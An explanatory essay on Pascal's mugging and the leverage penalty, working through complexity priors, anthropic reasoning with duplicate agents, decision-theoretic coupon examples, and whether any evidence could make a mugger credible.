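# Pascal's Mugging and the Leverage Penalty When the Agent Has Many Duplicates

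## Pascal's mugging, the leverage penalty and duplicate agents

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcomes. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In a Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a small payment and promises in return to affect an enormous number of people. Hardly anyone would believe the stranger. But the stranger can name any number, and if it is large enough, paying has the higher expected value even when the chance that the stranger is honest is tiny. The name alludes to Blaise Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God worthwhile if there is any positive chance that God exists, though the mugging needs only finite rewards.

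One well-known reply to Pascal's mugging is the leverage penalty. The more people an offer would let you affect, the less likely it is that you, out of all those people, are the one in a position to affect them, and on this view the fall in probability cancels the rise in stakes. The reply is easiest to state for a single decision-maker. But a large enough universe may contain a great many duplicates of you who hear the same offer and answer it as you do, and it is not obvious that the cancellation still holds in that case.

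### The mugger's number

The problem and its name come from *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky 2013) turns the threat into an offer: the stranger claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world as one of many computer simulations, and who will save 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people in return for the five dollars. The change doesn't affect the comparison of expected values, since in both versions 3↑↑↑↑3 more people live if you pay, and the offer is easier to calculate with.

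The arrows are a notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.

Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all 3s, 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, too few to write this number out in ordinary digits, and the mugger's number is larger still because it has a fourth arrow.

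Doubt about the stranger's story should lower its probability, and a complexity penalty is a standard way to do this. It sets a prior probability (the probability before any evidence comes in) that halves with each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis. Solomonoff induction, the best-known formal version, measures the description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts out at 1 in 1,048,576, which is a severe penalty by everyday standards. A Matrix Lord takes many more bits than the two English words suggest, because a full description has to include the physics of the higher universe and the state of mind that leads its inhabitant to bargain with people in alleys.

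This penalty is enough to deal with a mugger who offers to save a googol (10^100) people. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, a 332-bit description already lowers the probability to about 10^-100, and describing the Matrix Lord quite plausibly takes more than 332 bits. For the same reason, Yudkowsky is not troubled by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, in which the mugger offers a quintillion (10^18) days of happiness. He would put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10^18. But if the mugger offers a googolplex lives, 10 to the power of a googol, the description would need more than a googol bits to keep pace. That is vastly more bits than there are atoms to store them, even though the number itself can be written in half a line. A penalty that is exponential in the length of the description cannot offset any number that takes two or more rounds of exponentiation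 to build.

It is clearer now than in 2007 how short the descriptions can be. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) gives a 49-bit program whose output exceeds Graham's number, written in a bare language without built-in arithmetic or even numbers. Graham's number comes from applying a certain rule 64 times, and the first application already yields 3↑↑↑↑3. So a number far larger than any the 2007 mugger mentions can be described in 49 bits, for a penalty of roughly 1 in 563 trillion. Using another programming language would change the bit count by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages, which is too little to offset a number this large. Yudkowsky made the same point by imagining a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters, then a 1. Multiplying that by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

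Several early commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* thought the possibilities cancel out, because the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people if you pay the five dollars as if you don't. Yudkowsky answered that an agent that computes the two probabilities has no reason to expect them to be exactly equal, and that with these stakes any difference decides the choice. Even a difference of one part in two to the power of a googolplex, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration. A person can reasonably just disbelieve the stranger, but Yudkowsky was worried about a machine built to follow the calculation, which would have no instinct to dismiss the threat.

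### The leverage penalty

Later in the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson responded to suggestions that worlds with huge numbers of victims should have a low probability in themselves. He thought it a better bet to assume a "low correlation" between such worlds and the powers that an arbitrary stranger claims to have. On this view, the vast population may well exist, but any particular person's claims are unlikely to have any bearing on it.

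Hanson's remark contains no formula. The proportion came in the reply by Yudkowsky, who saw that 3↑↑↑↑3 people cannot all have sole control over one another's existence, and concluded that one has to penalise "by a proportional factor" the probability that any one person's decision settles the fate of the lot. The name "leverage penalty" arrived with *Pascal's Muggle*, which credits Hanson with the rationale and combines the new penalty with the old one. If K is the number of bits it takes to describe a world in which the offer is genuine, and N is the number of people at stake, then

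probability that you can save N people ≈ 2^-K × 1/N.

The stakes are N lives, so the expected number of lives saved is

2^-K × (1/N) × N = 2^-K.

N cancels out of the expected value, so a mugger who raises the number from a googol to 3↑↑↑3 gains nothing, and loses a little if the larger number takes more bits to describe.

Whether 2^-K is worth five dollars depends on what else five dollars can do. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that the more than $1.45 billion it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives. That is about $4,300 a life, so five dollars saves roughly a thousandth of a life. Without evidence in the mugger's favour, paying is therefore worthwhile only if 2^-K is above 1/1000, which would require the whole story of the Matrix Lord to fit into fewer than ten bits, and it plainly does not.

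That verdict depends on both factors. The leverage factor stops the size of the promise from mattering, and the complexity factor makes the remaining expected value too small to pay for. In one of the dialogues in *Pascal's Muggle*, the person being mugged applies the leverage factor alone and assigns a probability of exactly 1 in 3↑↑↑3 that 3↑↑↑3 people will be saved. The offer then comes to one expected life for five dollars, which is an excellent bargain by GiveWell's figures, and the mugger and the target end up haggling over a smaller rescue for a penny.

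The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers why the probability should fall exactly as 1/N. If it falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, the mugger can eventually win by raising the offer. If it falls faster, the agent becomes inconsistent. It may refuse one request for twenty dollars yet agree to two thousand requests for a penny, each with a proportionately smaller promise attached, although the total payments and promised rewards are the same. A strictly proportional fall avoids both problems. This seems right, but it is a reason to want the factor to be 1/N, not a reason to believe that it is. The belief has to rest on a count of how many people could be in the position of the person with the power, and that count needs more care once the same position can have many occupants.

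### What a copy is, and how to reason as one

A copy, or duplicate, of you is an agent that has the same evidence and reasons the same way, and therefore chooses as you do. It may be in another galaxy or inside a computer, as long as neither of you can tell from what you see or remember which one you are.

Such copies might exist in very large numbers for several reasons. If the universe is infinite and matter is arranged more or less at random, every arrangement recurs somewhere. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* recalled an estimate that a person's nearest exact duplicate is some 10^(10^29) away, a number so large that it hardly matters whether the unit is metres or light years. A googolplex is far larger, so a universe big enough to hold the mugger's beneficiaries at ordinary densities would also hold a vast number of duplicates. *Pascal's Muggle* considers the possibility that each time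 somebody has the experience of looking around a given room in basic reality, the same experience occurs in 10^20 simulations run by later civilisations. If the mugger's story is true, somebody who can run worlds on a computer could also run this alley many times. There are also far fewer than 3↑↑↑↑3 ways to build a human mind, so a population of that size must consist almost entirely of repeats.

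All of this makes it hard to set aside the possibility that you have copies standing in front of muggers, especially since the problem is about possibilities with tiny probabilities. It doesn't show that you do have such copies.

An agent who may have copies must decide two things that ordinary agents need not: how likely it is to be in a world with many copies rather than few, and whether to take credit for what its copies do. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2011) works through a small case that raises both problems in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person in a closed room. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical people in two identical closed rooms. Nobody else exists. You wake up in such a room. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

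Self-sampling means reasoning as if you were a random member of all the people in a given world. Each world keeps its prior probability, so heads stays at 1/2, and if the coin fell tails you are equally likely to be in either room. Self-indication weights each world's probability by the number of people in it who have your evidence. The tails world has two such people and the heads world has one, so tails is twice as likely as heads, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3.

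Self-sampling and self-indication give closer answers when there are bystanders. If there are also a million people who never enter a room, about one person in a million wakes in a room after heads, and about two in a million after tails. Someone who reasons by self-sampling should then treat waking in a room as evidence for tails at odds of nearly two to one. Armstrong points to this dependence on who counts as a possible "you" as a known difficulty for self-sampling. In a mugging everybody counts, so self-sampling depends on the share of a world's people who get the offer, while self-indication depends on their number.

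Probabilities alone do not determine what you should do. Suppose a machine in each room sells a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails, and all profits and losses go to a cause that you and any copies of you support. What is the most you should pay for a coupon?

Causal decision theory judges an act only by what that act itself brings about. Your purchase does not cause anything in the other room, so you count one coupon. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what you should expect given that you do it, including what your copies then do. If you buy, the person in the other room is buying as well, and in the tails world you count two coupons. Combining each theory with each way of locating yourself gives these highest prices:

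| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Self-indication | £2/3 | £4/5 |

The two entries of £2/3 match because, as Armstrong notes, an evidential reasoner who uses self-sampling usually acts just like a causal reasoner who uses self-indication. The evidential reasoner gets the factor of two from the copy's purchase, and the causal reasoner gets it from the probability of tails. The £4/5 entry comes from applying the factor twice. At a price of 75 pence, people who follow that policy cost their cause an average of 12.5 pence per toss.

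Updateless decision theory gets to £2/3 by another road. It has an agent choose the policy that is best by the prior, without first asking which copy it is. Before the toss, the policy of buying at price x has an expected profit of

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below £2/3. An early statement of the idea happens to be in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* itself. Wei Dai, who later developed updateless decision theory, warned there that it is easy to apply the same weighting twice by accident, and recommended asking whether you would prefer "everyone in my position" to choose one way or the other, while ignoring the question of which universe you are probably in.

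All these prices assume that a gain to two copies is twice as good as a gain to one. In Armstrong's analysis, people who care about the average outcome among the copies should pay no more than £1/2, even when they choose by policy. How value adds up across copies is therefore a separate assumption, and for now every life saved counts in full.

### A mugging with numbers in it

A numerical example helps show how copies affect the leverage penalty. Under one hypothesis, you are in an honest world where the mugger keeps the promise, and under the other, you are in a trick world where the mugger is a fraud and the payment does nothing. Copies of you exist in both worlds and cannot tell which one they are in.

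| | Honest world | Trick world |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 10^-12 | 1 |
| Copies who get the offer | m | M |
| Effect of each payment | saves s = 10^100 other people | none |
| Total population | about m × s | M ÷ r = 1,000 × M |
| Cost of each payment | 1/1000 of a life | 1/1000 of a life |

The prior weight of 10^-12 corresponds to a complexity penalty of about 40 bits, which is generous to the mugger. The number s is only a googol, far smaller than the numbers usually written with up-arrows, but multiplying it by 10^-12 still leaves 10^88 expected lives. The honest world has a population of about m times s because each of the m copies has a separate googol of people to save. In the trick world, a stipulated share r = 1/1000 of the people get an offer like this one, and the size of that share will matter.

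The quantity to watch is the expected gain from paying divided by the expected cost, both in lives. If it exceeds 1, you should pay. Somebody who ignores the leverage penalty gets

10^-12 × 10^100 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^91,

and hands over the money without a second thought.

Now take the simplest case with the penalty, where m and M are both 1 and you reason by self-sampling and causal decision theory. In the honest world only one person in 10^100 gets the offer; in the trick world one in 1,000 does. Getting the offer is therefore strong evidence for the trick world, and the odds of honesty drop from 10^-12 to

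10^-12 × 10^-100 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^-109.

Multiplying by the 10^100 lives gives an expected gain of 10^-9 of a life, while accepting the offer gives up 10^-3. The ratio of gain to loss is 10^-6, so the offer falls short by a factor of a million, and the ratio would be the same if the mugger had promised a googolplex of lives. This calculation compares a world with one honest offer to a world with one fraudulent offer, so it leaves open how the ratio changes as m and M grow.

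## The case that the penalty still works with copies

The case that the penalty still works rests on counting how many people can hold power over how many others. Under self-sampling and causal decision theory, the ratio stays at 10^-6 however large m and M become. Each extra copy in the honest world comes with another googol of people who need saving, so extra copies don't make the offer any more common.

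### How many people can be responsible for X others

A reference page on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Pascal's Mugging*, describes Hanson's suggestion as penalising hypotheses in which you can affect very many people who have no such power over you.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky loosens this so that several people can share the power. He calls people "solely responsible" for an event if the causal chain leading to it goes through no more than ten people's decisions. He also counts a decision as settling someone's fate only if no more than about ten decisions that weighty could go into how the person's life turns out. A person's fate can therefore be settled on at most about ten occasions, by at most ten people each time.

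Suppose N people exist, and we list every pair of a decider and a dependent, meaning someone whose fate that decider settles. Each person appears as the dependent in at most 10 × 10 = 100 pairs, so the list has at most 100N entries. A decider responsible for X people accounts for X entries, so there are at most 100N/X such deciders. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is therefore at most 100/X.

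The tens are arbitrary, and larger groups can go in their place. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived are jointly responsible for 10^80 centuries of future life. With 10^11 people sharing the responsibility, the prior chance of being one of them is about

10^11 × 10 ÷ 10^80 = 10^-68,

which is small, but not too small for ordinary evidence to overcome.

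This count does not require the deciders to be different people. A thousand identical deciders take up a thousand times as many entries as one does, and the world must contain enough dependents to fill them. So the bound of 100/X holds even if all the deciders are copies of you.

One commenter on the post thought that the leverage penalty was simply the correct way to do probability and should never have been left out. Suppose an oracle tells you there is a 0.0000007% chance that aliens will arrive next year and declare a random person Overlord of Earth. Your chance of becoming Overlord is that figure divided by seven billion, because the aliens still have to pick you. Hanson also commented that he had not been misunderstood and that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, though he expected people to come up with scenarios that cause problems for it. Several commenters did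 so in the same thread.

### Impact exerted equals impact received

The counting argument is a special case of a simple identity. Write a(i, j) for the good that person i's decision does to person j, and for simplicity let all the effects be benefits. Person i's leverage is the sum of a(i, j) over every j. What person j receives is the sum of a(i, j) over every i. Then

sum over i of (leverage of i) = sum over j of (amount received by j),

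because both sides add up the same table of numbers, one by rows and the other by columns. Dividing by the number of people shows that average leverage equals the average amount received. If nobody can receive more than B, average leverage can't be more than B either.

If average leverage is at most B, this also limits how common great leverage can be. If a fraction f of people each have leverage of at least X, they contribute at least f × X to the average, so f × X ≤ B and f ≤ B/X. Yudkowsky's bound is the case where B is 100.

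In a world of ten people where one person can save the other nine, that person has a leverage of 9 and the others have none, so the average is 0.9. Duplicating the whole arrangement a thousand times gives ten thousand people, of whom a thousand have a leverage of 9, so the average is still 0.9.

The identity is only useful if B is a sensible number, and counting the same benefit more than once can inflate it. Suppose a thousand people must all pay to save one stranger. If each of them takes credit for the whole life, the stranger is counted as having been saved a thousand times. The limit of ten decisions excludes this. Double counting isn't a problem in the running example, because each copy has a separate googol of people to save, but it will matter once you take credit for what other copies choose.

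The identity is arithmetic and doesn't determine how likely you are to be any given person in the table. With self-sampling, your expected leverage in a world is the average leverage of the people in it.

### The running example with any number of copies

The honest world contains m copies who get the offer and m × s people they could save. By self-sampling, the chance of being one of the copies is

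m ÷ (ms + m) = 1 ÷ (s + 1),

and m has dropped out. Each payment saves s people, so the chance multiplied by the impact is s ÷ (s + 1), which for a googol is 1 for all practical purposes. With a million copies, for instance, the honest world has about 10^106 people and a million offers, which is still one offer for every 10^100 people.

The number of copies in the trick world also cancels, since M of its 1,000 × M people get the offer. The rest of the calculation is the same as with one copy in each world, so the ratio is still 10^-6 and you should refuse, whatever the values of m, M and s. Self-sampling removes m from the probability, and causal decision theory keeps it out of the stakes, because you count only the googol of people your own five dollars would save.

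Having the copies share their beneficiaries doesn't help the mugger. Suppose 10^50 copies all get an offer to save the same googol of people. The chance of being one of the copies rises to about 10^-50, but each person can be saved only once, so each payment saves an average of only 10^50 people. Multiplying that number by the chance of being a copy gives 1 again.

Another commenter remarked that the penalty looks a lot like the complexity of locating you among all the possibilities. It takes about 332 bits to single out one person from 10^100. Singling out one person from 10^106 takes about 352 bits, but if a million of those people are copies of you, you can leave out the 20 bits that specify which copy you are, which brings the total back to 332.

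### Dust specks in a googolplex of simulations

A scenario in the comments on *Pascal's Muggle* seems to make great leverage common. A Matrix Lord runs simulations of human civilisation one after another, and in each of them approaches a few carefully selected people. Anyone who pays five dollars prevents one dust speck from entering one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. The commenter suggests that perhaps one in a billion points in such a world has this influence. If so, the chance of being a payer is a manageable 10^-9, while each payment prevents a googolplex of specks. A dust speck is a trivial harm, but a googolplex of them would far outweigh five dollars.

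By the identity, though, somebody has to be on the receiving end of all this. Consider a simulation that comes after a googolplex of others. Each earlier simulation had one payer for every billion inhabitants, and each of those payers has the power to prevent one speck in this one. That makes a googolplex of preventable specks for every billion inhabitants, or

10^(10^100) ÷ 10^9 = 10^(10^100 − 9)

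for each person. A century has about three billion seconds. Someone who would otherwise get a speck in the eye every second for a hundred years can be spared about 3 × 10^9 of them, so B is 3 × 10^9 specks. The share of people who can each prevent a googolplex of specks is then at most 3 × 10^9 divided by a googolplex, nowhere near one in a billion.

The commenter adds that nearly everyone turns the Matrix Lord down, so the specks do land in people's eyes. The number you get therefore limits how far along the line of simulations you can be. After j earlier simulations, the average inhabitant would get j ÷ 10^9 specks from earlier refusals. Even if you get as many as 100,000 specks in a lifetime, you can't be further along than about simulation 10^14. The chance of being that near the start of a line of a googolplex simulations is about 10^14 divided by a googolplex, which restores the leverage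 penalty.

If the Matrix Lord made the simulations larger, each person would get fewer specks, but payers would become rarer in the same proportion. The offer avoids the penalty only if each person can receive an unlimited number of small effects. That requires a life long enough for a googolplex of separate specks, with the last one mattering as much as the first. B then has no upper bound, so the identity no longer limits average leverage.

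### Paperclips, animals and very long lives

In the cases so far, the person asked to pay could have been one of the people who need saving, which is why it is surprising to be the one who can save them. One commenter asked about an AI that cares only about paperclips and is offered 3↑↑↑↑3 of them. Paperclips don't think, and the AI knows that it isn't one, so it has no reason to find its position surprising.

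This would undo the result in the running example. Suppose the googol of people behind each offer are replaced by a googol of animals, each animal's life counts as one life, and the honest world has a thousand people per offer, as the trick world does. If only people are in the pool, the chance of getting the offer is 1/1000 in both worlds, so the odds of honesty stay at 10^-12 and the ratio goes back up to 10^91.

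The same commenter also objected that an AI that applied the penalty only to itself might advise a stranger to accept an offer that it would refuse in the stranger's place. Someone else imagined bystanders who overhear the mugger. They could believe the offer because they have no leverage, but if they stepped in to help, their probability of success would fall sharply. Self-sampling avoids both problems. If ten people overhear each offer in both worlds, the factor of ten cancels, and the bystanders arrive at the same odds as you, 10^-109. Being near a genuine offer is improbable whether or not you are the one with the five dollars.

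Yudkowsky responds to the paperclip problem by applying the counting argument to a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are the basic elements of a world and whose arrows show what affects what. In a finite graph, a randomly chosen node has at most about a 100/3↑↑↑3 chance of having a unique influence over 3↑↑↑3 others. Paperclips and animals consist of nodes just as people do, so the count includes them too. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that this approach was probably general enough to work.

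Yudkowsky also uses nodes to answer offers that concern only one person. In one example, a madman claims to have an immortality drug and a self-repairing spaceship, and to know that the universe will last another 3↑↑↑3 years. He threatens to keep you tied up on board for all of them unless you pay five dollars. Yudkowsky points out that every moment of the victim's life needs nodes to carry it. Your present moment would be one of an enormous number in that life, and it would be very odd to find yourself so near the beginning. One reader wasn't sure that this sort of reasoning applies to moments of the same life, since you remember being your earlier self but not your later one. Another thought the claim improbable because the spaceship's chance of breaking down in any given year would have to be around 1 in 3↑↑↑3.

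In another variant, the mugger promises a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good experience. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could have such a moment without a brain of about 3↑↑↑3 atoms. He may be right, but this is a conjecture about minds, and counting nodes can't establish it. If a small brain could hold unlimited value, B would be unlimited too.

Counting nodes also changes the arithmetic. If a person takes up c nodes and each of the s things at stake takes up d, the chance that a random node belongs to a payer is about c ÷ (s × d). Multiplying by s gives c ÷ d. If a person has a million times as many nodes as a paperclip, the expected number of paperclips is a million instead of one, before the complexity penalty. This ratio doesn't depend on m or s, so the mugger still gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

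A more awkward consequence is that the node count favours universes full of densely packed simulations over a sparse universe like ours, as a commenter noticed after working out a version of it. An ordinary universe is mostly rock, gas and starlight, while a Matrix Lord could pack simulated people closely together. In the running example, the node count multiplies the ratio of 10^-6 by the number of nodes per person in the trick world divided by the number per person in the honest world. If the trick world uses more than a million times as many nodes per person, the ratio exceeds 1 and you should pay.

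That difference doesn't seem far-fetched to me, given how small the mass of the Earth's population is compared with the mass of the Earth. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he considered penalising hypotheses for the time and space their computations need. He asked whether he would then have to believe that galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less space to compute.

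The hardest case in the thread imagines a world with hypercomputers, machines that can do more than any ordinary computer. A few people outside the machines use them to run arbitrarily many happy animals, or humanlike beings who see a floating tag saying they are in a simulation. You are not an animal and you see no tag, so you can tell at once that you are not one of these beings. The commenter who proposed the case thought such a world very improbable, but did not think its improbability grew in proportion to the number of lives in it.

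Yudkowsky first replied that the missing tag is overwhelming evidence that you are one of the few outside. On reflection he admitted, "That does sound like a problem." He then wondered whether the missing tag might be evidence against the whole world being real, since only a tiny fraction of its people lack tags. This reasoning is correct under self-sampling over everyone, tagged or not. Your evidence is extremely rare in that world, which makes that world less probable relative to others, even though you would know exactly where you were if you lived there.

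But including animals in the pool has a drawback, which Yudkowsky also noticed. The reasoning resembles the doomsday argument, which infers from your early place in history that vast numbers of people are unlikely to come after you. Observing that you are human would be strong evidence against every world with an enormous number of animals, even if no mugger had ever spoken to you. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can leave animals out of the pool, but then the penalty doesn't apply to an offer to save animals.

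### Reality-fluid

The first commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* called the idea a kludge, a patch over two theories that don't work together. The post answers this by describing what the world would have to be like for the combined penalty to give the true frequencies.

The argument starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every mathematically possible universe exists. Each universe gets an amount of "magical reality fluid" equal to its complexity penalty, 2^-K, and divides it equally among its causal nodes. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node therefore gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of that universe's fluid. Yudkowsky chose the silly name as a reminder that he was confused about the subject. He saw a resemblance to quantum mechanics, where a fixed total also seems to flow between configurations and divide among worlds.

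Duplicates can't increase the supply. An honest universe has the same 2^-K to share out whether it contains one copy of you or 10^50, each with a googol of dependents. In the second case there are more copies, but each has a thinner share. The commenter who worked out the node count gives a formula for this. If a program of K bits runs for t steps, and n of those steps correspond to observers with your evidence, the universe gets a weight proportional to

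2^-K × n ÷ t.

This is self-sampling over steps of computation instead of people. Duplicating everything multiplies n and t by the same factor, so the weight doesn't change.

Yudkowsky mainly uses the picture to show that the two penalties are consistent, since it describes a possible state of affairs that satisfies both. He agreed that it still felt "pretty unnatural", and he wasn't endorsing Tegmark's multiverse as true. Some readers dismissed the multiverse as untestable, which is a reasonable complaint about it as physics but doesn't affect the point about consistency.

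I think the division into equal shares is more open to doubt. Two commenters considered rules that give some nodes more fluid than others, including one that gives a node more if a short program can pick it out. The person to whom a Matrix Lord makes a genuine offer is easy to pick out, because "whoever gets the offer" is a short description. Suppose 100 bits are enough to find the payers in the honest world. Their share is then about 2^-100, or 10^-30, instead of 10^-100. Multiplying that by a googol lives gives about 10^70 instead of 1, and the mugger wins. So the penalty works only if a conspicuous position in the world gets no more weight than an obscure one, and the reality-fluid picture assumes this without an independent reason.

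### Why the complexity penalty is still necessary

Even with equal shares, the leverage factor alone isn't enough to block the mugging. In the penny dialogue, where the mugger's target leaves out the complexity penalty, every promise is worth one expected life whatever its size, so a penny buys as many expected lives as five dollars.

The running example goes wrong in the same way without its complexity penalty. If the honest world has a prior weight of 1 instead of 10^-12, the expected gain is 1 ÷ 10^-3 = 1,000 lives. The cost is still a thousandth of a life, so the gain is a million times the cost. Refusal is correct only if the honest world's prior weight is below 10^-6, which corresponds to a complexity penalty of about 20 bits. Ten of those bits offset the low cost of the payment, and the other ten offset the rarity of such offers in the trick world, where only one person in 1,000 gets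 one.

Adding up all the possible offers can also give an infinite total. If the chance of saving N people is 1/N for every N, each value of N contributes one expected life, and there are infinitely many values. You then can't compare paying with anything else. With both penalties, a hypothesis of K bits contributes at most 2^-K × B. In the standard set-up, where no program is the beginning of a longer one, the 2^-K terms for all programs add up to at most 1. The total expected leverage before any evidence is therefore at most B, even when the sum includes worlds with every possible number of copies.

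One commenter wondered whether the leverage factor was then unnecessary, since the probabilities of all possible population sizes must add up to 1, and so the probability of a population of N should eventually fall faster than 1/N anyway. That is true for most large numbers, but another commenter pointed out that a complexity penalty makes 3↑↑↑3 far more probable than most numbers of similar size, because its description is so short. The mugger can always choose a number like that.

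## Whether the mugger can ever become credible

The mugger has so far produced no evidence beyond a story. A penalty strong enough to cancel a promise of any size might also cancel any proof the mugger could offer. Yudkowsky calls someone whom no evidence could convince a Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

### Two doubts about one offer

You can doubt the mugger in two ways. First, the mugger may be lying or deluded. This doubt need not depend on N, the number of people the mugger promises to save, because someone who ran our world on a computer might save a googol people as easily as a million. Second, you can doubt that you are the one person on whom N others depend, and the leverage penalty makes this doubt grow with N.

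Suppose the chance of honesty is 10^-12, the prior weight of the honest world in the running example, and the chance of being in that position is 1/N. The expected number of lives saved by paying is then:

| | N = 10^100 | N = 10^200 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about honesty alone | 10^88 | 10^188 |
| Doubt about leverage alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both doubts | 10^-12 | 10^-12 |

The earlier figure of 10^-9 was a thousand times larger because it also allowed for the rarity of such offers in the trick world.

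In Nick Bostrom's version of the mugging, the mugger gets Pascal to consider only whether the mugger is honest. He asks Pascal how likely he is to keep any promise he might make, and names the reward after hearing the answer. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues the dialogue with a Pascal who won't answer. This Pascal compares the question to a game of naming the higher number, which the second player can always win.

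They also argue that the request itself should make you more suspicious. A being with vast powers hardly needs your wallet, so people without such powers are much more likely to ask for it. This is a good reason to think the mugger is less likely to be honest, but it lowers the probability only by a fixed factor. A large enough N can offset any fixed factor, and only the doubt about leverage grows as fast as N.

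### When the sky opens

In the central story of *Pascal's Muggle*, a stranger offers to save a googolplex people for five dollars. You refuse because you put the probability of having that much influence at about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes then turn into black robes with tiny galaxies inside them, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The stranger also offers to rearrange the planets, or to let you examine the program that runs the googolplex lives. You still refuse, because you can accept that you are talking to a Matrix Lord but not that your five dollars will save a googolplex people.

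Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bringing odds of one in a googolplex up to even therefore takes a likelihood ratio of a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). Yudkowsky considers a century of sensory data at a megabit a second, where each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, and estimates that it could provide a likelihood ratio of about 10^(10^26) to 1 "at the absurdly most". His own inputs give a lower limit of roughly 10^(4 × 10^16) to 1, because a century supplies about 3 × 10^15 bits, each worth a factor of at most 10^12. Both figures are far below a googolplex. Long before the evidence reached that ratio, you would have to take seriously the possibility that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and faked the whole experience.

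One commenter objected that a bit of sensory data is not the same as a bit of evidence. Probability theory allows you to assign a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 to the next bit being a zero, and then a single zero could overturn the most extreme prior. Another commenter replied that for that to work, you would have to be equally sure that you would never hallucinate a zero. This reply seems right. The reliability of your senses sets the limit, and a faster stream of data would help only a little.

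The problem also affects ordinary science. A few days later in the story, you are working at a physics institute when a colleague brings you simple equations that explain dark energy and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. You work out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy for computation and create about a googolplex people. Anyone who destroyed civilisation today would prevent all those lives, so the equations imply that people now on Earth can affect a googolplex others. You therefore tell her the equations must be wrong. She wonders whether her own actions might have perfectly balanced effects on the future. But only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, and you reckon that her share of the influence can't reasonably be below one part in ten trillion, so she would still affect about 10^(10^100 − 13) lives.

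You can count people and still accept the physics if you are almost certain that civilisation will end before the descendants who would outnumber you exist. This is the doomsday argument again, and near-total certainty about the future is no easier to justify than near-total certainty about dark energy.

### Why 10^80 lives are not too many

If the equations had implied 10^80 centuries of future life, your colleague would have had a much stronger case. The prior chance of being among the hundred billion humans responsible for a future of that size is about 10^-68, as before. Since 2^226 is about 10^68, 226 bits of evidence are enough to raise this to even odds. Your eyes take in a megabit a second, and although most of it is repetitive, the rest is more than enough. If only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries belong to people on early Earth, looking around an ordinary room gives you experiences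 that almost nobody else in the history of the universe will have.

Believing that you matter even among humans takes only a little more evidence. If 10,000 people make a major contribution to saving that future, the chance that a given human is one of them is one in ten million, so you need another 23 bits or so of evidence to believe you are.

Yudkowsky warns against dismissing such evidence on the grounds that many people wrongly think they are important. You could make the same objection to every later piece of evidence, so no amount of evidence could overcome even one-in-a-million odds. By that reasoning you should also doubt that you live on Earth, since real Earthlings are so rare and influential.

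The leverage penalty therefore doesn't protect against arguments with large but plausible stakes. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) argues that someone who maximises expected utility should make every decision, however small, for the sake of long-term human wellbeing. Something may be wrong with that conclusion, but a prior of 10^-68 isn't enough to avoid it.

### Experiences as rare as your leverage

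Your experiences can be rare enough to support a claim that your leverage is 10^80, but not that it is a googolplex. Yudkowsky says that, to be coherent, your picture of the universe has to imply that your experiences are at least as rare as your leverage is large.

The requirement follows from the fact that average leverage can't exceed B, the most that any one person can receive. Suppose a share f of all people have exactly your experience, and you can't tell which of them you are. Your expected leverage is then the average within that group. Even if the group holds all the leverage in the world,

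expected leverage ≤ B ÷ f.

On early Earth, f is 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^-69. If B is one century of life, you can expect to affect up to 10^69 centuries, which is an equal share of 10^80 centuries among 10^11 people.

No scene in an alley is rare enough to justify an expected leverage of 3↑↑↑3. If 3↑↑↑3 people existed, an enormous number of them would hallucinate the same scene by chance. Some Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly out of randomly moving matter, would have the same false experience. Almost everyone who saw the sky open and heard this offer would be wrong about what was happening.

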